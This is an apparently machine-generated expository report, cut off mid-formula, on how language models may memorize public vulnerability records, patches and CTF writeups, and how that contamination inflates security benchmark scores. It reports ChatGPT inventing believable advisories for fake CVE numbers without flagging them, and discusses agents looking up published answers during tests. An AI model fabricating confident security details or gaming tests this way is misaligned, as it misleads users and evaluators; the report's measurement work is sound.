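# Memorization of public vulnerabilities, security patches and capture-the-flag solutions by language models

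## How public vulnerability records reach a model, and what counts as memorizing them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to read private data, crash the program or take control of it. Researchers test language models on vulnerabilities mainly by asking them to find the flaw in a piece of code, write a fix, or build an input that triggers the flaw. These tests usually use vulnerabilities that are already public, because testers need to know where the flaw was and how the maintainers fixed it to grade an answer, and the public record is the easiest place to learn that.

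Public vulnerability records are on the web, and developers train language models on large collections of public text and code. A model that gives the right answer on a test may have worked it out from the code or may have seen it in training, and the score is the same in both cases. Researchers use the term "contamination" for this overlap between a test and the training data. Korda and Evron (2026) argue in *OpenAnt*, which describes their vulnerability scanner, that because public examples are probably in the training data, high accuracy on them "may reflect memorization rather than genuine vulnerability reasoning". Measuring how often this happens requires more exact terms, most of which can be illustrated with one old bug.

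### One bug and its traces

LibTIFF is a library for handling TIFF image files. Version 4.0.7 included a program called tiff2pdf, whose function `t2p_readwrite_pdf_image_tile` contained an off-by-one error. A count was wrong by one, so a specially made image could make the program access memory past the end of a block.

On 4 January 2017, Mariš (2017) opened a ticket about the bug on the public tracker of Red Hat, a Linux company. The ticket is a few lines long and gives the function's name and the kind of error. It links to LibTIFF's own bug report and to the developer patch, the code change the project's maintainers made to fix the vulnerability. It also links to a proof-of-concept input, a file that triggers the vulnerability and usually crashes the program. Collections of training text would probably leave this file out because it is an image, but its name is ordinary text and contains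 "libtiff" and "heapoverflow".

The ticket also points to the assignment of a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, CVE-2016-10094. A CVE is a numbered public record of one known vulnerability. Its one-sentence description gives the type of error, the function, the file (`tools/tiff2pdf.c`) and the version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2016-10094* prints this sentence above seven references, including the patch and a Gentoo blog post of 1 January 2017. The sentence appears word for word in Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-10094* (2016), in *CVE-2016-10094* (2017) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and in *CVE-2016-10094* (2017) from OSV, a database for automated tools, so a crawler that missed one copy could still have collected another.

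Researchers then gather such records into datasets. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) describe one, Big-Vul, in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*. Their script downloaded CVE entries, kept those that linked to a public code repository, followed the links to the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the vulnerability, and recovered each affected function as it was before the fix. Big-Vul covers 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 projects, with CVE entries from 2002 to 2019. The LibTIFF entry meets the script's criterion because its references include a GitHub commit. The dataset-sharing site Hugging Face hosts an unofficial copy of Big-Vul, whose *Dataset Card for "bigvul"* lists columns for the function before the fix, the function after it, whether it is vulnerable, the CVE number and the commit message. The site also hosts a copy of CVEfixes, a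 similar dataset, which has the code before and after the fix, the difference between them and the CVE number. These tables put a fix and its CVE number in one row, whereas the Red Hat ticket links to the patch and the CVE assignment separately.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges also leave public records. These are hacking exercises in which organisers plant a flaw in a program and players exploit it to recover a secret string, the flag. Players then publish writeups of their solutions, which usually describe the flaw and the input that exploits it, and sometimes include the flag. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum*, a 2025 course description, has students give models the server code of natas, a public series of web challenges, to see whether they can find, exploit and fix flaws such as command injection. A model that does well may be analysing the code, but its training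 data may also have included a writeup. A model that has memorized the flag can skip the rest of the work if the organisers have kept the same flag, and a memorized method helps even if they have changed it.

### Code, fix and label

The public traces of a vulnerability contain three things: the vulnerable code, the fixed code, and the label that tells which is which. A copy of LibTIFF's repository from 2016 contains the faulty function and a copy from late 2017 contains the repaired one, but neither copy labels the function as faulty or fixed. That label is in the CVE description, the ticket or the dataset row. A developer patch combines all three, since it shows the lines removed and added, often under a message that explains why.

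What a model gains from each depends on the task:

| In the training data | Finds the flaw? | Fixes the flaw? | Triggers the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable function, unmarked | No | No | No |
| Fixed function, unmarked | Only by comparison | Yes | No |
| CVE sentence with function and file | Yes | No | No |
| Developer patch with its message | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Proof-of-concept input | In part | No | Yes |

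The distinction between training on a function and training on its label matters most for detection tests, in which the model must classify functions as vulnerable or not. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) raised this point in *DIVERSEVUL* about their own experiments, which tested eleven kinds of model on 18,945 vulnerable functions they had assembled and on older datasets. They noted that six of the models had trained only on code, so these could have trained on functions from the test set but were unlikely to have trained on descriptions of which ones were vulnerable. Repeated training on a function does not help a model classify it if the label never appeared with the function. A model that had memorized the fixed version might detect that a line is missing from the vulnerable one, but functions change for many reasons, and without the label nothing identifies this change as a security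 fix.

Their results allow a rough check on this. PolyCoder, one of the six, had trained on more than 24,000 C and C++ repositories, while GPT-2 Base had trained on web pages. Chen and colleagues then trained both further on the same labelled examples and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged. With the largest training set, PolyCoder scored 32.0 and GPT-2 Base 33.0; with a smaller one, PolyCoder scored 33.5 and GPT-2 Base 31.2. Training on unlabelled C code seems to have helped PolyCoder little. The CodeT5 models, which had also trained on C code, did much better, at about 45, which Chen and colleagues attribute to special training tasks such as predicting variable names. They could not measure how much of the test set any model had already seen, so the comparison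 is suggestive at best.

The reassurance does not apply to current general-purpose models, which train on prose as well as code. Some public text even puts code and its label in the same string. In one user's upload to Hugging Face, records begin with a tag marking the code that follows as vulnerable, and the title of the fixing commit appears later in the record.

Labels can also be wrong, and on a mislabelled function a model that has memorized the label will outscore one that analyzes the code correctly. Dataset builders usually mark every function that a fixing commit touched as vulnerable, although such commits often clean up harmless functions too. When Chen and colleagues checked 50 "vulnerable" functions from their own dataset by hand, 60% of the labels were right, compared with 36% for 50 functions drawn from Big-Vul and two similar datasets. One dataset on Hugging Face lists the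 same short function twice under CVE-2022-2889, once as benign and once as vulnerable, with identical text, so no analysis of the text could produce both labels.

### Exposure, memorization and lookup

In this report, exposure is the presence of an item in a model's training data, whether or not the model can recall it. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce or use a specific training item that it could not have worked out from the input alone. Other sources use such terms more loosely. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no unified definition of contamination, and cites one proposal that counts a string as memorized if a prompt shorter than the string is enough to reproduce it.

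A model can memorize a vulnerability in more than one form. Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) is a well-known example. OpenSSL (2014), the project behind a widely used encryption library, announced on 7 April 2014 that a missing check in its "heartbeat" feature could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory to whoever was connected. A model that had memorized the patch verbatim could continue it line by line from its opening. A model could also recall only a fact about the bug, such as its location. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives this as the function `dtls1_process_heartbeat`, at line 1462 of `ssl/d1_both.c`. A model that has memorized only this location can pass a detection test without being able to write out any of the code, and a test for verbatim copying would miss that memorization.

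An answer counts as memorization here only if it depends on knowledge of the particular item, rather than on general knowledge of the bug type. A programmer who has learned never to trust a length received over the network would spot Heartbleed on a first reading. A model may have learned that rule from articles about Heartbleed itself, but if it applies the rule to a function it has never seen, it is using the skill the test is meant to measure.

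It is hard to show that a model has recalled a fact, even when its answer is correct. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), ChatGPT received 100 real security advisories and gave the correct CVE number for 94 of them. If an advisory's text contained the number, or a link that included it, the model only had to copy it. In a second experiment, ChatGPT wrote advisories from 100 real CVE numbers and then had to identify each number from the text it had written. It recovered the original number in 1% of cases.

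Test design can limit how much a model gains from vague memorization. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) built a benchmark from 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications, all public on GitHub, and think some or all were probably in the training data of the models they tested. (They also sell one of the scanners they compare.) Of the 796 labelled places in the code, 120 are traps that look dangerous but are safe. Pellew and Raza point out that a model that has memorized only that a certain file has many vulnerabilities will wrongly flag the traps. The traps don't affect a model that has memorized the exact vulnerable line from a published walkthrough.

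Recall also has to be distinguished from lookup, which means fetching a published answer during the test. Lookup became a concern with agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a shell, a debugger or a code editor, and sometimes a web connection. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025), which covers finding the commit that fixed a given CVE, suggests letting agents search the web for clues, as engineers do. That is sensible for a security team, but it gives away the answer in a test of whether a model can find or fix a bug by itself. Choosing bugs from after the end of a model's training data prevents only recall, while cutting off the network prevents only lookup.

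A model may rely little on memory when it is given a text to work from. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) presents a way to estimate how much of a model's answer comes from supplied text. In its experiment, models were asked about 500 CVEs, each time with another CVE's record in place of the correct one. The models often accepted the wrong record and reasoned from it, and the attribution pattern was similar to the pattern with the correct record. Weak recall of most CVEs would be unsurprising, since more than 300,000 exist, but the experiment shows only that the models relied on the supplied text over recall. A model may still know a good deal about a CVE when no record is supplied.

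### How much of a score memory can explain

Suppose a model has memorized a share *c* of the items in a test. It succeeds on those at a rate *m*. Without memory it would succeed at a rate *u*, on any of the items. Its score is then

S = c·m + (1 − c)·u

Had it never met the test items, it would have scored *u*. The difference is the inflation, the part of the score that would vanish:

S − u = c·(m − u)

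Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a quarter of the test is memorized (*c* = 0.25), and that the model solves 90% of memorized items (*m* = 0.9) and 40% of the others (*u* = 0.4). The score is 0.225 + 0.3, or 52.5%, and the inflation is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percentage points. The inflation is less than a quarter of the score because the model would have solved 40% of the memorized items anyway.

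Memorized items may well be easier than the others, though the formula assumes they are not. Heartbleed is a short mistake that has been explained many times, and its patch has spread widely. BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* imports it into Google's version of the library. McNamara (2014), in *CVE-2014-0160 heartbeat*, added it to the LibreOffice repository the day after the announcement. AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, keeps Henson's 2014 patch in its own repository. Suppose the model could solve 70% of the memorized items without memory (again an invented figure). The score would stay at 52.5%, but the inflation would drop to 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 points. Comparing memorized items with the rest would show the same 50-point gap in both cases.

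The number of copies does matter, at least under laboratory conditions. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early and small language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with half of a labelled test set. They split the test set at random, so the seen and unseen halves were equally hard. They then measured how much better the model predicted the labels of the seen half (memorization) and how much better it did on the actual task for that half (gain). With 200 copies of a set of sentences graded for sentiment, memorization reached 60 points and gain almost 40. But with more Wikipedia text in the mix, one model showed 15 points of memorization and less than 1 point of gain. In the terms of the formula, *m* had fallen almost to *u*, so memory added almost nothing to the score. These numbers do not transfer to current systems, because BERT learned by filling in blanked-out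 words and models that learn by predicting the next word memorize considerably more, but the distinction between memorization and gain still applies.

Their design also lets testers calculate the inflation without knowing which of the seen items the model memorized. If a share *e* of a test was in the training data, and the seen and unseen items are equally hard, the inflation equals *e* times the gap between the scores on the two groups. Outside a laboratory, though, testers rarely know *e*, and vulnerabilities do not become famous at random, so the seen and unseen items may not be equally hard.

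Researchers have therefore tried to get at memorization or inflation from several sides:

- A completion probe gives a model the start of a known text, such as a function up to its faulty line, and checks whether the model continues with the original.
- Where developers publish their training data, as the makers of the code model StarCoder did, researchers can search it for the test items, which establishes exposure and leaves recall open.
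- Membership inference is for data that stays secret: researchers guess from a model's outputs or probabilities whether an item was in it.
- A perturbation test changes an item's surface while keeping its meaning, and a fall in performance may point to memory or merely to fragile reading; *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) cites earlier work in which changed function or variable names led to wrong answers in 26% of cases.
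- A seen-against-unseen comparison sets scores on older items against scores on items from after the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data is said to contain nothing new.
- Reading an agent's trace, the log of its commands and written reasoning, can show for a single case whether the agent analysed the program, fetched a writeup or produced the answer with no visible work.

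## Asking Copilot to complete code just before a known vulnerability

The natural place to cut the code in a completion probe for a vulnerability is just before the faulty lines. If the model then writes those lines or the maintainers' fix, that code may have been in its training data.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, which they later revised. Copilot, GitHub's code-completion tool, suggests the next lines as a programmer types. At the time it ran on Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on public code, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models have memorized. The experiment still matters because later probes share its design and its main weakness. Asare and colleagues wanted to know whether Copilot makes the same security mistakes as human programmers,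 and they raised memorization only as a possible explanation of their results.

### The experiment and its results

They started from Big-Vul, the dataset of CVE-linked fixes described earlier, which contains 4,432 fixing commits. Copilot could write in only one place at a time, so they kept only the 2,226 commits that changed a single continuous block in a single file. They worked through these from newest to oldest and stopped once they had 153, because each one took a good deal of manual work. The CVEs in the sample date from 2017 to 2019.

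For each sample, the researchers made three files: the vulnerable version, the fixed version, and a prompt. The prompt was the vulnerable file without the vulnerable lines or anything after them. If the flaw was a missing line, they cut the file where that line should have been. They prepared the files in a separate text editor so that Copilot could not take the answer from an open file. Then they opened the prompt in the editor running Copilot, put the cursor at the end and accepted the first suggestion that contained code.

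Copilot's text exactly matched the vulnerable code in 35 cases and the fix in 31. Three graduate students then compared the other 87 outputs with both versions, without knowing which version was vulnerable. When at least two of them agreed on a version, Asare and colleagues added the output to that group, which put 16 more cases in the vulnerable group and 8 more in the fixed group. The final count was 51 vulnerable (33.3%), 39 fixed (25.5%) and 63 neither (41.2%).

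Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, since it avoided the original flaw two times out of three. The comparison favors Copilot, because every sample is a place where a human had already made the mistake. They also did not check whether the 63 unmatched outputs had flaws of their own.

The results varied by type of flaw. For improper input validation, every output that matched either version matched the vulnerable one. For integer overflows and null pointer dereferences (using an address that points to nothing), Copilot produced two vulnerable outputs for every three fixes. The counts for each type are small, but Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot does better on flaws that are easy to avoid.

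The share of fixes also rose with the CVE's publication year, from 15.7% of the 51 samples from 2017 to 25.7% of the 70 from 2018 and 40.6% of the 32 from 2019. The share of vulnerable outputs stayed between 31% and 35%.

### Two of the completions

One sample comes from code for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless cards. The function reads a device number and a target number from a request. The original code checked only that the request contained a device number, so a request with no target number led to a null pointer dereference. The prompt stopped just after the word `if`, and Copilot supplied the rest:

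```c
u32 device_idx, target_idx;
int rc;
if (!info->attrs[NFC_ATTR_DEVICE_INDEX] ||
    !info->attrs[NFC_ATTR_TARGET_INDEX])
    return -EINVAL;
```

This is the developers' fix. Copilot may have recalled it, as specific names like `NFC_ATTR_TARGET_INDEX` suggest, or inferred it from the prompt. The first line of the extract declares both a device index and a target index, so checking for both is a natural next step. The prompt also included everything earlier in the file, where other functions may make the same two checks.

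In another sample, the flaw was a missing line, `cpu = cpumask_first(mask);`. Both the vulnerable version and Copilot's completion go straight from an error check to an expression beginning `event_data->snk_config`. Asare and colleagues counted this as reproducing the vulnerability, although Copilot only had to omit a line to do so. Copilot's output as printed is not a verbatim copy, because it lacks a comment that the original has just before the `event_data->snk_config` expression.

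### Telling recall from a likely guess

Asare and colleagues found "no definitive evidence of memorization". They cite GitHub's estimate that Copilot copies snippets of more than 150 characters from its training data about 1% of the time. Most outputs in their test were longer than that, and more than half matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version, so they doubt that copying explains everything. But GitHub's estimate is a poor guide here because it covers Copilot's suggestions in general, whereas these prompts were the word-for-word openings of files from public projects, where copying is most likely. The figure of more than half also includes outputs that the students judged close enough, while exact matches made up 43%.

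Inferring memorization from a match is equally unreliable. Programmers make some mistakes over and over, and a model that has learned how people usually write code will make them too. Short fixes can usually be written in only a few natural ways. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for detecting contamination in bug-fixing tests, adds that both inferences can be wrong, because a model can work out the developers' patch from context, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently.

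The length of a match is one way to tell memorization from prediction. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model with no memory of a file predicts each token (a word or part of a word) correctly 90% of the time. It would reproduce a 10-token line about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, but a 100-token passage only about once in 38,000 attempts. Real code is more repetitive than this example assumes, but a long exact match is still much stronger evidence of memorization than a short one. Asare and colleagues did not break down their matches by length.

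Testers can also look for details that are hard to guess, such as rare identifiers or the exact wording of a comment. Wu and colleagues choose snippets that occur several times within a project, because models remember repeated text better, and cut each snippet just before a word that few other projects use. They then measure how well a small language model, which should have little memory of the project, can predict the word from context. If it predicts the word easily, completing the snippet correctly is weak evidence of memorization.

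They treat each snippet as a trial. If *P*₀ is the chance of a correct completion when the model has never seen the project, the probability of at least *k* correct completions out of *n* is

p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With *P*₀ = 0.1, their suggested default, at least 4 correct completions out of 20 would happen by luck about 13% of the time, and at least 7 about 0.2% of the time. In practice they give more weight to rare and surprising words. They also remove near-duplicate snippets, since the formula assumes independent trials.

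This shows that the model trained on the project, not that it remembers a particular fix. To find out whether the training data also included the fix, Wu and colleagues check the project's public history, without querying the model, to see if the fix was still in place at the training cutoff. This second step shows only that the model was exposed to the fix. They tested the method on ordinary bugs in Python and Java, using three models whose training data is public, and it wrongly flagged at most about 10% of clean items.

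The most direct control is to run the same probe on files written after the training cutoff. A model cannot have memorized those, so its match rate on them is the rate to expect from guessing. Asare and colleagues had no such group because their newest samples date from 2019, and GitHub released Copilot in 2021. This control can also fail when new files reuse older code. Wu and colleagues used projects created after the cutoff as negative examples, and about 90% of the false alarms in their project test came from new projects that had reused older code.

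The rise in fixes by year does not fill this gap. If Copilot remembered fixes better the longer they had been public, the trend should have gone the other way. But memory could explain the rise differently. Wu and colleagues note that dataset builders usually collect the latest copy of each project. A copy made in 2020 would contain a file fixed in 2019 almost as it was just after the fix, while a file fixed in 2017 would have had more time to diverge from the prompt. That would raise the share of fixes for recent CVEs without changing the share of vulnerable outputs, which matches the results. However, the 2019 figure rests on only 13 fixes, and the projects and types of flaw may have differed from year to year.

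*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to check for memorization in repair tests without new files. The tester tells the model that the flaw is on a line far from the real one. A model that reasons from this false location is very unlikely to arrive at the developers' fix, so if it produces that fix anyway, it more likely memorized it. A capable model might still notice the real flaw and ignore the false location, particularly if it can see the whole function.

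### Old bugs reproduced to the letter

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar probe on more models. They used Defects4J, a well-known collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. These are general bugs, and most have no CVE. They kept the 546 whose fix changed existing lines, gave each model all the code before the buggy line, and compared the first line it wrote with the buggy and fixed originals. To count near matches as well as exact ones, they scored each output's similarity to both originals by averaging two measures of shared text.

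GPT-4o wrote the historical bug exactly in 27.8% of cases and the historical fix exactly in 27.7%. Of its completions that were closer to the bug than to the fix, 82.6% were identical to the bug. For the other six models, this share ranged from 15.0% (Gemma-7B) to 51.1% (GPT-3.5). The abstract gives an average share of 44.44%, but the seven models' shares in the results average 36.7%, or 39.8% if all the completions are pooled.

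Guo and colleagues treat exact matches as a sign of memorization, which has the same problem as the Copilot results. In their opening example, a programmer had written `p1.getPathIterator(null)` where the code needed `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The programmer seems to have copied the line for the first object and forgotten to change the name. A model that tends to continue patterns could make this mistake without having seen the file.

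Their data does contain better evidence, though, in a second experiment on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023 that models are less likely to have trained on. They ran two of the models on it:

| | GPT-4o, Defects4J | GPT-4o, ConDefects | Gemma-7B, Defects4J | Gemma-7B, ConDefects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the bug | 27.8% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Identical to the fix | 27.7% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
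| Share of buggy completions identical to the bug | 82.6% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

Guo and colleagues think these results confirm their earlier findings, because both models still produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones, or more. But the rate at which GPT-4o copied bugs exactly fell by more than three quarters, to about the same rate as Gemma-7B's. If the newer code were simply harder to predict, Gemma-7B's rate should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o had memorized many of the Defects4J bugs, while Gemma-7B, a small model, had memorized few. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections contain different programs and GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the newer ones.

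For a second comparison, Guo and colleagues had the models complete 546 ordinary lines of similar structure, taken where possible from the same files. GPT-4o reproduced 33.5% of these exactly, but on the bug-prone lines it matched either the bug or the fix 55.5% of the time. Having two possible targets makes a match easier, yet the other six models all matched less often on the bug-prone lines than on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5, for example, matched 45.4% of the ordinary lines and 39.6% of the bug-prone ones. So GPT-4o seems to have memorized the lines with a public bug history unusually well, as one would expect if its training data included copies of Defects4J.

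Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may copy less. DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the bug exactly in 11.9% of the Defects4J cases and the fix in 13.9%. Guo and colleagues did not report a ConDefects result for this model, so we can't tell how many of those matches came from memorization.

### Starting from a CVE number or a description

A completion probe misses a model that remembers only where a flaw is. Testers can look for that kind of memory by giving the model the CVE number or a description instead of the code.

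In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, whose experiments date from April to June 2024, ChatGPT did very badly at describing vulnerabilities when given only their CVE numbers. A single rater compared its descriptions for the 100 real CVE numbers with the real descriptions, and judged 95 totally different, 3 quite different and 2 somewhat different.

The invented answers were convincing, and the rater found 96 of the 100 advisories believable on their face. ChatGPT also wrote believable advisories for 97 of 100 made-up CVE numbers. When asked directly whether those numbers were real, it did not flag any as fake. A confident answer about a CVE is therefore not evidence that the model remembers it, and testers have to check each detail against the record.

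ChatGPT may well have copied the 94 CVE numbers it gave correctly when shown the text of real advisories. The example record printed in the paper has the CVE number on its first line, and the described procedure has no step that removes it. The 100 CVEs were drawn at random from GitHub's advisory database, so most were probably obscure, and ChatGPT's failure to describe them is weak evidence about famous bugs like Heartbleed or about newer models.

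Models also bring up CVE numbers unprompted. *BountyBench* (2025) tests agents on finding, exploiting and fixing flaws in real software. A search of its logs found 192 detection runs in which the model mentioned at least one CVE. The number was right in 49 of them, about a quarter, and wrong or invented in the rest. Only 3 of the 49 runs succeeded at the task. All 3 were on the curl data-transfer program, and the agent had been given a vulnerability report with the number in its title. So the model never both recalled the right number on its own and found the flaw in the same run. An agent could also use what it remembers about a bug without naming it, which this count would miss.

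*Favia* (2026) describes an agent that judges whether a commit fixes a given CVE and has a tool for looking up CVEs. The paper treats a verdict reached without using this tool as a possible sign of memorization. The sign is weak, since a commit message may make the answer obvious.

The closest tests of whether models can name a file from a description alone come from ordinary bug fixing. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, 2025) gave models the text of a bug report from SWE-bench, a popular test built from GitHub issues, and asked for the path of the faulty file without showing them the project. A correct path could come from memory of that bug, from general knowledge of how the project is organised, or from a file name in the report. A similar test for CVEs could rule out the last two by giving only the CVE number. A model that named the function `t2p_readwrite_pdf_image_tile` when told only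 "CVE-2016-10094" could hardly have guessed it.

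## Searching training data for vulnerability benchmarks, and guessing membership when the data is secret

A completion probe gives only indirect evidence of what a model trained on, whereas a search of the training data can find the test items themselves. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the public training data of StarCoder, Hugging Face's 2023 code model, for samples from 83 software-engineering benchmarks, six of which test vulnerability detection or repair. It found very few copies of the vulnerability samples, but its method could detect only some kinds of copy, so the true number could be higher.

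### How the search works

The 83 benchmarks contain about 109,000 samples in Python, Java, C and C++, and StarCoder was trained on about 46 million files in those languages. Pairing every sample with every file in its language gives 1.7 trillion pairs. Zhou and colleagues narrowed these down with MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing, which developers also use to remove duplicates from training data.

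The program first splits each text into n-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent tokens. Zhou and colleagues set *n* to 2, so each text became a set of neighbouring pairs. The resemblance between two sets A and B is their Jaccard similarity, the number of pairs they share divided by the number of different pairs in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take a made-up length check with an off-by-one error, followed by its fix:

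```c
if (len > max) return -1;
if (len >= max) return -1;
```

If `-1` counts as one token, each line has nine tokens and therefore eight pairs. The lines share six pairs, and each has two others that involve the comparison sign. There are ten different pairs, so J = 6/10 = 0.6. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, so the search would not flag this match. In a function with 100 different pairs, the same edit would leave 98 shared pairs out of 102, and J would be 0.96. The search therefore treats the vulnerable and fixed versions of a long function as copies when the fix is this small.

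Calculating J for 1.7 trillion pairs of texts would take too long, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every token pair, and the program keeps the smallest number in each set. The probability that two sets have the same smallest number is J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each text a list, and the fraction of positions at which two texts' lists match is about J.

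Locality-sensitive hashing then cuts each list into bands and groups texts that agree on an entire band. With *b* bands of *r* numbers, the chance that two texts end up in the same group at least once is

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5 numbers (values chosen for illustration), this probability is about 97% for two texts with J = 0.7 and about 5% for two with J = 0.3. The program calculates the exact similarity only for pairs of texts that share a group, and flags the pairs above the threshold.

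The program flagged 6,643 pairs, or 6,691 by another count in the same paper. Eight annotators with at least four years of programming experience reviewed the pairs. Two labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted a pair as a duplicate if the code was identical apart from formatting and comments, or did the same thing with renamed variables or small additions and deletions. They rejected more than 70% of the pairs, including all 1,330 flagged for one Java code-review benchmark.

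### How much of the vulnerability data turned up

On average, 4.8% of the samples in a Python benchmark, 2.8% in a Java benchmark and 0.7% in a C/C++ benchmark had duplicates in StarCoder's training data. These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so one benchmark with many duplicates can raise them substantially. All of QuixBugs, a set of 40 short buggy programs, was in the training data because someone had copied its repository to GitHub and StarCoder's developers collected the copy. Without QuixBugs, the Python average would be about 2%.

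The vulnerability datasets came out much lower:

| Dataset | Task | Samples | Flagged pairs | Samples with a confirmed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul and CVEfixes, combined (C/C++) | Repair | 1,930 | 21 | 14 (0.7%) |
| Devign (C/C++) | Detection | 2,730 | 16 | 7 (0.3%) |
| D2A (C/C++) | Detection | 4,600 | 8 | 4 (0.1%) |
| VulnPatchPairs (C/C++) | Detection | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Vul4J (Java) | Repair | 35 | 0 | 0 |
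| VJBench (Java) | Repair | 15 | 0 | 0 |

That is 25 samples out of roughly 9,400. Exposure cannot inflate a score by more than the share of the test that the model was exposed to, so the 14 samples in the first row could add at most 0.7 percentage points to StarCoder's score, and only if it solved all 14 from memory and would have solved none otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues measured how StarCoder performs on leaked problems from APPS, a benchmark of general programming problems, but not on the leaked vulnerability samples. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked APPS problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a 4.9-fold difference. Memorization probably explains some of this difference. But many of the leaked problems came from people's collections of solutions to LeetCode, a site for interview practice, and problems that many people have solved and posted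 may also be easier. The leaked group is also small. The published percentages would fit a group of 45 problems, with the model solving six of them in one of three attempts each.

A large ratio can also occur with very little inflation. Zhou and colleagues report that 10.8% of APPS leaked, but their table lists 108 leaked problems out of 10,000, which is about 1%. Multiplying the leaked share by the 3.5-point gap gives an inflation of 0.04 points if the table is right, or 0.4 points if 10.8% is right.

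### What the search would miss

The most serious limitation is the difference in size between the texts. Big-Vul's samples are single functions, whereas StarCoder's training data consists of files, and the total of 1.7 trillion compared pairs is consistent with comparing each function to whole files. Suppose a function has 100 different token pairs and appears unchanged in a file with 1,000. All 100 match, but J is only 100/1,000, or 0.1. For J to reach 0.7, the file could have at most 142 different token pairs, so the function would have to make up most of it. C files usually contain many functions, so the search would miss nearly all of these copies.

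Zhou and colleagues found copies of 2 of the 483 samples (0.4%) from Defects4J, the set of Java bugs that GPT-4o often reproduced exactly. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, instead looked up whole repositories in The Stack, the collection of GitHub code from which StarCoder's data came. In each of the three versions they checked, they found 80% of the repositories behind Defects4J and between 61% and 65% of those behind BugsC++, a set of C and C++ bugs. These percentages overstate exposure to the fixes, because a repository can be in the collection without the fixed version of a particular file. Still, 0.4% is far too low an estimate of how much Defects4J code StarCoder could have seen.

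Zhou and colleagues also searched only part of StarCoder's training data: the Python, Java and C/C++ subsets, which hold 46 million of the 305 million files. They attribute the overlap with SWE-bench to GitHub issues in the training data, although the subsets they describe searching are code. A search of C files would miss any issue, commit diff, CVE description or blog post that discusses a vulnerability. These texts are the most likely to contain the label that a model must predict in a detection test.

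StarCoder may also be unrepresentative of other models, because The Stack contains only code under permissive licences. This excludes the Linux kernel, a major source of entries in vulnerability datasets. Developers who applied no such filter may have trained on much more of this code. Zhou and colleagues suggest that anyone testing a model whose training data is secret should search the largest open collection available. A match there is good reason to drop a test item, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a model trained on a larger collection never saw the item.

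### PrimeVul samples in StarCoder's data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VulKey*, checked a newer dataset, PrimeVul, against StarCoder's data. PrimeVul is an improved version of Big-Vul and CVEfixes. VulKey is a repair system that predicts what kind of fix a vulnerability needs, then has a fine-tuned StarCoder write it. It repaired 137 of the 435 PrimeVul samples it was tested on (31.5%). A sample counted as repaired if at least one of 100 attempts matched the developer's patch, ignoring spaces and comments.

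BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, provides a tool that checks whether code overlaps with the training data. The tool found an overlap for 13 of the 435 samples (3%), and VulKey had repaired 2 of these. At its overall rate, VulKey would have repaired about 4 of the 13, though a result of 2 or fewer would happen by chance about one time in six. Removing all 13 would raise VulKey's score slightly, to 32.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that memorization has a negligible effect, which is right for the samples that the tool identified.

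The paper does not say how much of a sample had to match. It also describes the tool as a check on input code, which in this test is the vulnerable function, so the check does not show whether StarCoder had seen the patches.

Their second argument does not depend on the tool. StarCoder fine-tuned on the same bug fixes and vulnerability fixes, but without VulKey's guidance, repaired 23.9%, compared with 31.5% for VulKey. Both systems start from the same StarCoder, so anything memorized in its original training should help both, and memorization is less likely to explain the 7.6-point improvement than the 31.5% itself. It could still contribute to the improvement, because a hint about the kind of fix could also help a model recall a patch.

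### Measuring how familiar a text is to a model

When the training data is secret, membership inference usually relies on how predictable a text is to the model. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. Write p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for the probability that the model gives the *i*-th token of a text after reading the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

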